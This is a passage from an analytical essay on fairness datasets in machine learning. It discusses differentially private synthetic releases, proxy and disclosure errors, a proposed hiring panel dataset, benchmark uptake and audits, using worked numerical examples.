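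The guarantee comes from adding random noise, which distorts the counts for small groups most. For a single count, a standard method adds noise with a typical size of √2/ε, or about 14 people at ε = 0.1. Noise of that size hardly changes a count of 1,000 approvals, but a subgroup of 20 people with 10 approvals could appear to have 24, or a negative number, before the software corrects such impossible values. Data released this way are therefore poorly suited to studying discrimination on several grounds at once, unless the original dataset is very large.

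In July 2026, Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested whether methods for reducing unfairness still work on such data (*Where to Intervene?*, 2026). Their benchmark uses Adult, COMPAS, the American Community Survey income task for Utah, and BiasOnDemand. Their main generator, AIM, picks the most informative small tables of counts, adds noise to them, and draws artificial people from a distribution that fits the noisy tables. They tried 12 privacy budgets from 0.05 to 20, eight fairness methods and three types of model, and repeated everything with 20 random seeds.

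The next table compares models trained on private synthetic data with and without a fairness method. A negative number means the method narrowed the gap between groups.

| Gap between groups | Average change, percentage points | Comparisons in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | −8.8 | 74.4% |
| Equal opportunity | −11.9 | 72.6% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 | 40.0% |

Fairness methods therefore still help on two of the three measures. Those that adjust a finished model's predictions offered the best balance of fairness and accuracy. They beat methods that change the training data in 72.8% of comparisons and methods that change the training process in 79.2%. The comparisons slightly favored them, however, because only the two more reliable of the three methods that adjust predictions were included. Learning Fair Representations brought gaps close to zero, but it greatly reduced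 accuracy and sometimes failed to produce a usable model on COMPAS.

Almost 21,000 comparisons make the averages look more certain than they are, because the comparisons all come from just four datasets. The benchmark also reduced every protected attribute to two groups, so its results don't cover subgroups.

A bigger limitation is that Angelozzi and Arcolezi's benchmark supports using synthetic data to develop fairer models, but does not show that outside researchers can use such data to find out how unfair a bank's existing system is. They trained their models on synthetic data but measured fairness on real records they had set aside. (They also used real records to adjust the predictions, although the ranking held when they repeated this step with private data.) An outsider with only the synthetic release would have to measure fairness on it too.

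| Form of release | Who can use it | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure access | Approved researchers | Measuring disparities in real decisions | Hard for others to repeat |
| Synthetic copy | Anyone | Comparing methods on a realistic task | Unknown distortion of disparities |
| Differentially private copy | Anyone | The same, with a limit on what it reveals about one person | Noise in small subgroups |
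| Generator with a chosen bias | Anyone | Checking whether a method finds a known bias | No evidence about real organisations |
| Published counts | Anyone | Comparing the groups listed | No other subgroups, no training of models |

An organisation can combine public synthetic data with remote analysis of the real records. Researchers could write their code on the synthetic copy and send it to the organisation, which would run it on the real records and return the checked results. The US Census Bureau has offered this for synthetic data based on one of its income surveys. But no form of release can supply an attribute that the organisation never recorded.

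### When nobody recorded the attribute

Organisations can infer the attribute, collect it from some people, or ask everyone and accept that many will not answer.

Inference is the cheapest, and its errors are easy to underestimate. Suppose a lender approves 400 of 1,000 women and 600 of 1,000 men, a gap of 20 percentage points. A researcher guesses each applicant's sex from shopping habits and is wrong about 15% of each group. If the mistakes are random, the measured gap shrinks by a known amount, where e is the error rate and the groups are equally large:

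measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap = 0.7 × 20 = 14 points

The software's mistakes may not be random. For example, women with high incomes might shop in ways the software associates with men, and also be more likely to get a loan. The table shows two extreme cases with the same error rate.

| People whom the software mislabels | "Women" approved | "Men" approved | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
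| A random 15% of each group | 43% | 57% | 14 points |
| 150 approved women, 150 refused men | 25% | 75% | 50 points |
| 150 refused women, 150 approved men | 55% | 45% | −10 points |

In the last row, the lender seems to favour women. A proxy's overall accuracy, often the only figure its makers report, is therefore not enough to judge a result. Researchers also need to know how often the proxy is wrong among approved and refused people in each group.

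Partial collection can supply that. If the lender asked a few hundred randomly chosen applicants for their sex, it could compare the answers with the software's guesses, separately for approvals and refusals. In the second row, the lender would find that about a fifth of the approved "men" are women, and the researcher could correct the estimate. A small, accurate random sample combined with a large file of guesses usually gives a much better estimate than the guesses alone.

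Voluntary disclosure may be skewed by who chooses to answer, although it looks more reliable because people know their own attributes. Wang and colleagues give the example of people who hide their gender when they apply for jobs in a field dominated by the other sex. Suppose an employer shortlists 80 of 200 applicants with a disability (40%) and 400 of 800 without one (50%). Half of the disabled applicants, mostly those with milder conditions, disclose their disability, and the employer shortlists 50 of these 100. It records the other 100 as having no disability and shortlists only 30 of them. The data then show a shortlisting rate of 50% for disabled applicants and 48% (430 of 900) for everyone else, so a ten-point disadvantage appears as a small advantage.

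The employer could reduce this error by recording "declined to answer" separately from "no", promising that recruiters will never see the answers, and asking again after the decision. An independent body might get more honest answers than the employer.

Wang and colleagues also describe training methods that need no attributes. These methods identify the people a model serves worst and try to improve its results for them. Outliers can distort this process, because the worst-served people may simply be those whose records contain mistakes. The methods may make a model fairer in practice, but they cannot be used to check whether it treats women and men equally.

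### What consent and payment involve

Some attributes, such as religion, will be missing from most datasets unless people agree to provide them. Sony's image benchmark, which used paid volunteers from 81 countries, shows that researchers can collect sensitive data openly. Consent has to be specific, so participants need to know who will use the data, for what, and whether it will be public. Under the GDPR, they can withdraw their consent later.

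When participants withdraw their data, benchmark results become harder to compare over time. If 2% of participants leave each year, results from 2026 and 2030 are no longer based on the same people. The publisher has to number each version, delete the withdrawn records from copies it controls, and rerun the standard models so that new results can be compared with them. Once anyone can download a file, deleting every copy becomes practically impossible, which is a reason to keep the most sensitive fields in a secure environment.

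Consent also has to be freely given. An applicant may fear losing the job if they refuse an employer's request, so an employer is badly placed to ask. Any payment should compensate people fairly for their time without being so high that someone short of money feels unable to refuse.

Finding participants may cost more than paying them. Suppose a study needs 770 people from a subgroup that makes up 0.5% of the population, and it pays €20 per participant and €1 per short screening interview (both prices are invented). The payments to participants come to €15,400, but the study has to screen about 154,000 people to find them, which costs €154,000. Disability organisations and religious communities could help recruit people far more cheaply, although their members may not be typical of the whole subgroup.

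Job applicants can consent to share their own answers, but they do not hold the employer's scores and notes. Under European law, anyone can ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. A study could help rejected applicants make these requests and donate the results. This would release some records without the employer's cooperation, but only for people motivated enough to ask.

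### A specification for a hiring panel

Hiring is a good place to start because even the Barcelona records, which come closest to showing every stage, omit applicants' qualifications and most of what employers did with the shortlists. The specification below is for a panel dataset that follows applicants through every stage and into their next job.

**Fields.** The real records should contain the following.

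| Part | Contents |
|---|---|
| Person | A code that links all of one person's applications, across employers and years |
| Protected attributes | Self-reported age, sex, ethnic origin, religion and disability, with "declined to answer" as a separate value |
| Qualifications | Education, experience and skills on the date of each application |
| Vacancy | Occupation, pay, hours, area and stated requirements |
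| Each stage | Date, result, any score and cut-off, software version, and whether a person or a program decided |
| People left out | Candidates whom a search never showed to recruiters |
| Later outcomes | Pay, length of stay and performance for those hired; next job and pay for those rejected |
| Sampling | Each person's chance of being in the panel |

Performance ratings can have label bias, so the file should also identify each rater by a code and include more objective results, such as length of stay. To reduce the problem of selective labels, each employer would pass to the next stage a small random share, perhaps 2%, of the candidates it would normally reject at the CV review. The recruiters at that stage would not know which candidates these were. An extra assessment takes a few hours, a much smaller loss than an unpaid loan. The experiment would show how rejected candidates perform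 in assessments and interviews, though not in the job unless some are hired.

**Sample size.** The last stage determines how many people the panel needs. Comparing two subgroups to within five percentage points takes about 770 people in each. If half of the applicants pass the CV review, half of those pass the assessment, and a fifth of participants withdraw or leave the questions on protected attributes blank, each subgroup must start with:

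n = 770 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8) = 3,850

Sex, ethnic minority status and disability, each with two values, form eight subgroups. At 3,850 people per subgroup, the dataset would need 30,800 people. Minority women with a disability make up perhaps 0.5% of applicants, so finding 3,850 of them would require a pool of 770,000. A large job platform might have that many applicants, but a group of ordinary employers probably would not. A more realistic first target is a margin of ten points, which reduces the requirement to 960 people per subgroup, or 7,680 in total, and the pool to 192,000.

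The applicants should come from at least 50 employers, so that one company's habits do not dominate the results. With 7,680 people, that is about 150 per employer, too few to rank individual companies. The panel could still measure discrimination across employers, and companies may be more willing to join if they cannot be ranked.

An independent research body would hold the data, with each applicant's explicit consent. Employers could not rely on Article 4a instead, because it forbids sharing the data and requires their deletion. The body would release the panel in three forms: counts for all subgroups above a minimum size, a differentially private synthetic copy that anyone can download, and secure access to the real records for approved researchers. It would replace employers' names with codes and agree in advance that employers cannot veto a publication.

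The documentation should define every value, and someone should check each definition against the original forms, because errors in German Credit's codes misled researchers for years. It should also explain how people entered the sample, what data are missing and why, and any changes to each employer's process during the study. The publisher should keep the original categories for ethnic origin and religion in the secure version, and recommend one standard way to group them and to split the data for testing. The publisher should also report the main disparities in the synthetic copy beside those in the real records, so that users can judge how far to trust the copy.

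**Upkeep.** The panel would need funding for at least five years, adding new applicants every year and following up with earlier ones after 12 and 24 months. A named team would handle withdrawals, publish a list of known errors, and give every release a version number. The team should decide at the start when it will stop recommending the data. Hiring software changes quickly, and without an end date the benchmark could stay in use after employers have replaced the systems it covers, just as Adult stayed in use after its data were out of date.

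## Whether more datasets would make systems fairer

A hiring panel of this kind is worth its cost only if hiring systems become fairer as a result. The case for filling the gaps, in hiring or anywhere else, rests on five premises:

1. Results on the present datasets do not carry over to the systems people actually face.
2. New datasets would measure the right thing.
3. Researchers would use them.
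4. Methods tested on better data would reach deployed systems.
5. The gain would outweigh the harm to the people recorded.

The first premise has the most evidence behind it and the fourth has the least.

### Carrying results over

The ranking of methods for reducing unfairness changes from one dataset to the next, as it did across FairGround's 136 scenarios. But chance could produce much of that change, because a model depends on the random sample it was trained on. For example, one model might wrongly flag 30% of group A and 20% of group B, while a second, trained on another sample of the same data, wrongly flags 20% of group A and 30% of group B. Each model looks unfair, but the average error rate across the two models is 25% for both groups.

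*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) reports this problem in COMPAS. Error rates for each group varied radically from one model to another, and most studies compare only a few models. Combining many models reduced the gap in false positive rates to between 1.8 and 3 percentage points, well below what much of the literature reports. Researchers could therefore fix part of the problem by averaging over many models, which takes computing time but no new data.

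This is a good reason to run better experiments, but it does not justify relying on the old datasets. If a disparity on COMPAS disappears when someone trains more models, the published result does not hold even on COMPAS. Simson and colleagues could also predict a substantial part of each method's effect from the properties of the dataset, so chance is not the whole explanation. Averaging does not remove label bias, because every model in the average learns from the same arrest records.

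Another objection is that one simple method may work best in every case. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) cites work by André Cruz and Moritz Hardt, who took the best available models and gave each group its own cut-off. They found that methods that change the training data or process never achieved a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy. If that held for every system, researchers would hardly need more datasets to choose a method.

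Defrance and colleagues found that the effect of a fairness correction on performance depends on whether the system produces decisions or scores. They tested ten correction methods on the American Community Survey tasks, including the one on public health insurance. When the model gave yes-or-no decisions about two groups, using a separate cut-off for each group kept accuracy at about 79%, the same as with no correction. When it gave scores, as a system that advises a caseworker might, the same method lowered the quality of the ranking from 81% to about 70%, on a scale where 50% is guessing. Another method did not lower the ranking quality.

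### Measuring the right thing

A new dataset can mislead as badly as an old one if researchers do not understand where it came from. Criminal justice is the best-documented case. In *It's COMPASlicated*, Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) object to using COMPAS and similar datasets as general-purpose tests of fairness methods, citing label bias among other faults.

US courts can hold someone before trial on only a few grounds, chiefly to prevent flight or violent crime. The datasets record missed court dates instead of flight. People miss court because of work, transport or scheduling, and these difficulties vary with race and class. A model that predicts missed dates may therefore label someone a flight risk when a text message or a lift would have been enough to get them to court.

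The columns that describe defendants have similar problems. In one study, police officers' records of a person's race were inconsistent for everyone except people recorded as Black. Bao and colleagues also quote a former public defender in New Orleans, who said the police constantly arrested Black men for trivial things, so three past arrests on a defendant's record meant little for a Black man but suggested serious trouble for a white man.

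Researchers who lack this context can get the test backwards. While reviewing papers, one member of the team several times found a high-risk prediction treated as the favourable outcome because the file codes it as "positive". A method for equal opportunity then equalises the chance of a high-risk rating among people who were later rearrested. The method may leave unequal rates of false alarms among those with most to lose, the defendants who would not have reoffended. Other papers count "granted bail" as a good result, although many defendants cannot pay and stay in jail.

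Even flawless data about the tool would not describe what happens in court. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 of 100 Black defendants and 70 of 100 white defendants. If judges reject 30% of these recommendations for Black defendants and 10% for white defendants, they release 49 Black defendants and 63 white defendants, so the court's decisions fail statistical parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it. Some studies suggest that judges depart from the recommendations more often for Black defendants, though the effect on detention is not yet clear. Local officials also decide what counts as high risk. Across different tools, the predicted chance of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% to 42%.

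Bao and colleagues ask researchers to work with specialists when they use criminal-justice data, and to use well-designed simulations when they only need a generic test of a method. They object to datasets without context, not to criminal-justice data or new datasets in general. A file that held the tool's score, the judge's decision and the reason for any departure would reveal the 14-point gap in the example.

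ABCFair provides a rare direct test of what changes when a dataset has better outcome labels. One of its datasets has two labels for each of 856 school students. The first is a guess by people researchers asked to predict how the student would do, and the second is the student's actual result. Defrance and colleagues trained models on the guesses, as a company might train on managers' opinions, and then scored the models against both labels.

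Fairer models were less accurate when tested against the guesses, which is the usual trade-off, but more accurate when tested against the actual results. The methods that had looked best on the guesses also did worse on the actual results.

In an invented example, 60 of 100 girls and 60 of 100 boys pass. Guessers predict every girl's result correctly but expect 20 of the 60 passing boys to fail.

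| | Model that copies the guesses | Fairer model |
|---|---|---|
| Girls predicted to pass | 60 | 60 |
| Boys predicted to pass | 40 | 60 |
| Accuracy against the guesses | 100% | 90% |
| Accuracy against actual results | 90% | 100% |

The second model gains accuracy only because it picks out the 20 passers among the 60 boys expected to fail. If it had picked 20 of those 60 at random, about seven would have been passers, and its accuracy against actual results would have been about 87%. Predicting equal pass rates would also have reduced accuracy if the girls had really done better than the boys. ABCFair therefore shows that a trade-off measured on biased labels may be an artefact of the labels, but it does not prove that fairness never reduces accuracy.

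The evidence comes from one small dataset, and the people who guessed had no power over the students. Defrance and colleagues add that some bias probably remains in the actual results, and that datasets with two labels are rare and often small. Still, the finding affects which gaps are worth filling first. A few thousand records with a second, more reliable label could correct a wrong ranking of methods, whereas a million more records with biased labels could make researchers more confident in it.

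### Uptake since 2021

Good datasets help only if people use them. The American Community Survey tasks of 2021 are the best test so far of whether people do. Simson and colleagues compared the datasets in their main sample with those in papers from two 2023 conferences.

| Dataset | Papers to June 2021 (280 uses) | Papers from 2023 (64 uses) |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 84 (30%) | 13 (20%) |
| COMPAS | 69 (25%) | 8 (13%) |
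| German Credit | 26 (9%) | 4 (6%) |
| American Community Survey tasks | Not yet released | 10 (16%) |

The share of the three long-popular datasets fell from 64% to 39%, though the comparison is rough because the earlier sample covers only classification with tabular data, while the later one includes other kinds of data. The new tasks ranked second within two years, but Adult was still first. Simson and colleagues described the new tasks as "complementing but not *retiring*" it.

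Later evidence is less encouraging. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) covers 48 papers on training a model across several organisations without pooling their records, and 33 of them used Adult. Nepomuceno and Petrillo list the nine most common datasets in software research up to September 2025. The new tasks are not among them, though the count includes papers from before the tasks were released.

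Researchers often know that the old datasets are poor. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) calls the survey tasks the improved version of Adult but still includes Adult "for parity with prior work". *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts the criticisms by Bao and colleagues but still reports results on COMPAS so that readers can compare them with those of an earlier paper. Each decision is reasonable for its own paper, but together they keep the old datasets in use.

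Conferences add to the pressure to use old datasets. Reviewers may reject a paper that omits a familiar benchmark, and authors sometimes have less than a week to run an extra experiment that reviewers want. Anyone can download a benchmark file in a minute, while getting access to court records can take months. Software also makes the old datasets easier to use. *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical*, for example, used IBM's AIF360 toolkit to run its experiments on five older datasets.

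The survey tasks succeeded partly because they are easy to download and involve much the same prediction problem as Adult. A hiring panel available only through secure access would have neither advantage, so its adoption would depend heavily on the public synthetic copy and on reviewers accepting it in place of Adult.

Researchers can also adopt a new dataset and discard what makes it better. *Privacy Cost as Equity Input* started with about 843,000 survey records from California, Texas and New York, drew a sample of 50,000, which is about the size of Adult, and reduced race to white and non-white. ABCFair shows how much such a reduction can hide. For each group, Defrance and colleagues divided the average score by the overall average and took the largest departure from 1:

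departure = max |group average / overall average − 1|

On the public health insurance task, an uncorrected model had a departure of 0.046 with two groups and 0.48 with combinations of sex, age and race. A departure of 0.48 means that some subgroup's average score was 48% above or below the overall average. Chance may explain part of the difference if the smallest subgroups had few members, but a researcher who kept only two groups would have seen almost no problem.

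Corrections to old data also don't spread reliably. A 2019 report explained why borrowers' sex cannot be determined from German Credit, but *Fair Finetuning Mitigates Distribution Inference Attacks*, from June 2026, still uses the dataset for that purpose.

### From papers to deployed systems

Even if researchers did switch and found out which methods work on realistic hiring data, an employer would still have to use one of them. Nepomuceno and Petrillo rated the 95 studies in their review on a nine-level scale that runs from a basic idea to a technology proven in operation. They placed 50 studies at levels three to five, where a method has at most passed early validation, and only 11 at the top two levels. In 82 of the studies, every author worked at a university or research centre, and only seven studies dealt with deployment.

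Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, say that real-world adoption of fairness tools is limited and that many practitioners do not know the tools exist. Of the 62 open-source tools they collected, only 32% had code changes within the past year. A tool without recent changes may still work, but a bank would hesitate to build on unmaintained software.

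Some evidence supports the other side. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (2025) examined projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that use fairness software, and found that the use of bias-reduction methods had increased over the years. In 37.9% of the projects, developers had changed the training data to reduce bias. But a GitHub project may be coursework or a demonstration, and banks seldom publish their lending code there. The increase shows interest among programmers, which is weaker evidence than a change in how a lender treats its applicants would be.

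Some obstacles to fairer systems would remain even with more datasets. Defrance and colleagues point out that a company that bought a finished model without its training data cannot apply a method that changes those data. Methods that adjust the model's output may need each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. Most US creditors generally cannot collect an applicant's race, so they cannot use a method that sets cut-offs by race, however well it performs on a benchmark.

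One obstacle to fairer systems is that practitioners have little guidance on which method to choose. Better datasets could remove it by including applicants and decisions like the ones practitioners deal with.

Datasets can also lead to changes in a system without any new method. The Swedish benefit data gave critics evidence to cite against that model, although its end can't be attributed to the data alone because a regulator was also inspecting it. ProPublica's COMPAS file served the same purpose before it became a benchmark. Using data this way avoids both slow uptake among researchers and slow adoption by companies, but it requires records from a real system. The fourth premise is therefore much stronger for data on actual decisions than for general-purpose benchmarks.

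### Counting vulnerable people

To measure discrimination against a religious minority, someone has to record who belongs to it, and others may later use that record against its members. During the Second World War, the German occupiers of the Netherlands used population registers that recorded religion to find Jews for deportation. In the United States, the Census Bureau supplied counts of Japanese Americans in small areas, which helped the army remove them to internment camps.

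The American case shows that a data release can look safe and still be dangerous. The counts named nobody, but police can use such counts to decide which streets to search. Consent and secure access reduce the risk to people in a dataset, but they protect the rest of the group less. If a few thousand Muslims donate their job applications, someone with access could train a model on them to guess the religion of applicants who never took part.

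The main reply is that discrimination can't be proved without measuring it. The Dutch student-grant score did not use migration background, yet students with a non-European background still faced extra surveillance. The auditors could show this only because the national statistics office held the figures. In their study of neglected groups, Simson and colleagues argue that avoiding such attributes only prevents researchers from noticing and remedying existing harms, though they add that fairness research should not carelessly override data protection.

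This reply justifies measurement by somebody, which is a weaker conclusion than a file that everybody can download. Measurement also needs fewer people than a register. Take two groups of equal size and a lender that approves about half of all applicants. By the formula that Singh and colleagues give, the number of people needed to detect a ten-point gap in approval rates is:

n = [(1.96 + 0.84)(0.5 + 0.5) / 0.10]² = 784

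A national register of religion would expose millions of people to answer a question that a sample of about 800 can settle. A sample carries far less risk if it is held by a body with no power over the people in it and has a set deletion date. The date protects people if a later government wants to use the data for other purposes, but it also limits how long a panel study can follow them.

The balance of benefit and harm depends on the attribute. Employers and banks usually know their applicants' sex and age already, so a careful open release adds little danger. For religion, sexual orientation or immigration status, an open file could easily do more harm than good. Where the state persecutes a group, even a secure file might do more harm than good.

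### Auditing each system on its own data

Slow adoption suggests a more direct approach, auditing every deployed system on its own records. The auditor studies the applicants whom the system affects, so no result has to carry over from one dataset to another. The audit can cover the staff as well as the software. Bao and colleagues quote the view that the important question about a risk tool is whether its use leads to more disparate outcomes than the status quo or other alternatives. An auditor can examine this with records from before and after the tool's introduction, but not with a benchmark that covers one period under one set of rules.

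For an applicant who wants to know whether a particular employer's software is fair, an audit is better evidence. But auditors face the same data gaps as everyone else. The Barcelona audit had no information on qualifications, and the Dutch audit's data included reviewed outcomes for only about 1% of students.

Auditors also depend on the organisation's cooperation, and outsiders usually cannot check the auditors' calculations, as with the British assessment of the model that selects benefit claims. With an open benchmark, anyone can repeat the analysis, and a critic who suspects that the researchers chose a convenient measure can try another.

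An audit may show that a lender's model is unfair but not which of ten corrections would help, unless the auditor can retrain the model. With an open benchmark dataset, researchers can compare all ten before the lender refuses anyone. Small organisations need benchmarks most, because their own records cover too few people. If an employer has 200 applicants a year and a subgroup makes up 0.5% of them, about one applicant a year will belong to that subgroup, so no audit of the employer's records could detect discrimination against it. The employer could still choose software that had done well on pooled data from many employers.

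Open data also let researchers test the audits. Jafta and colleagues learned that their audit missed most unfair systems, but only because they had simulated cities with known unfairness. A regulator that relied on audits alone might accept a series of passes without learning how much the audits missed.

Audits could supply some of the missing data if regulators required auditors to deposit their findings in a common format. Psychologists who study risk tools already have a 50-item reporting checklist, which makes their studies easier to compare. Fairness auditors could adopt a similar checklist that includes approval and error counts for every subgroup above a minimum size. In the EU, organisations that rely on Article 4a could probably deposit only such counts.
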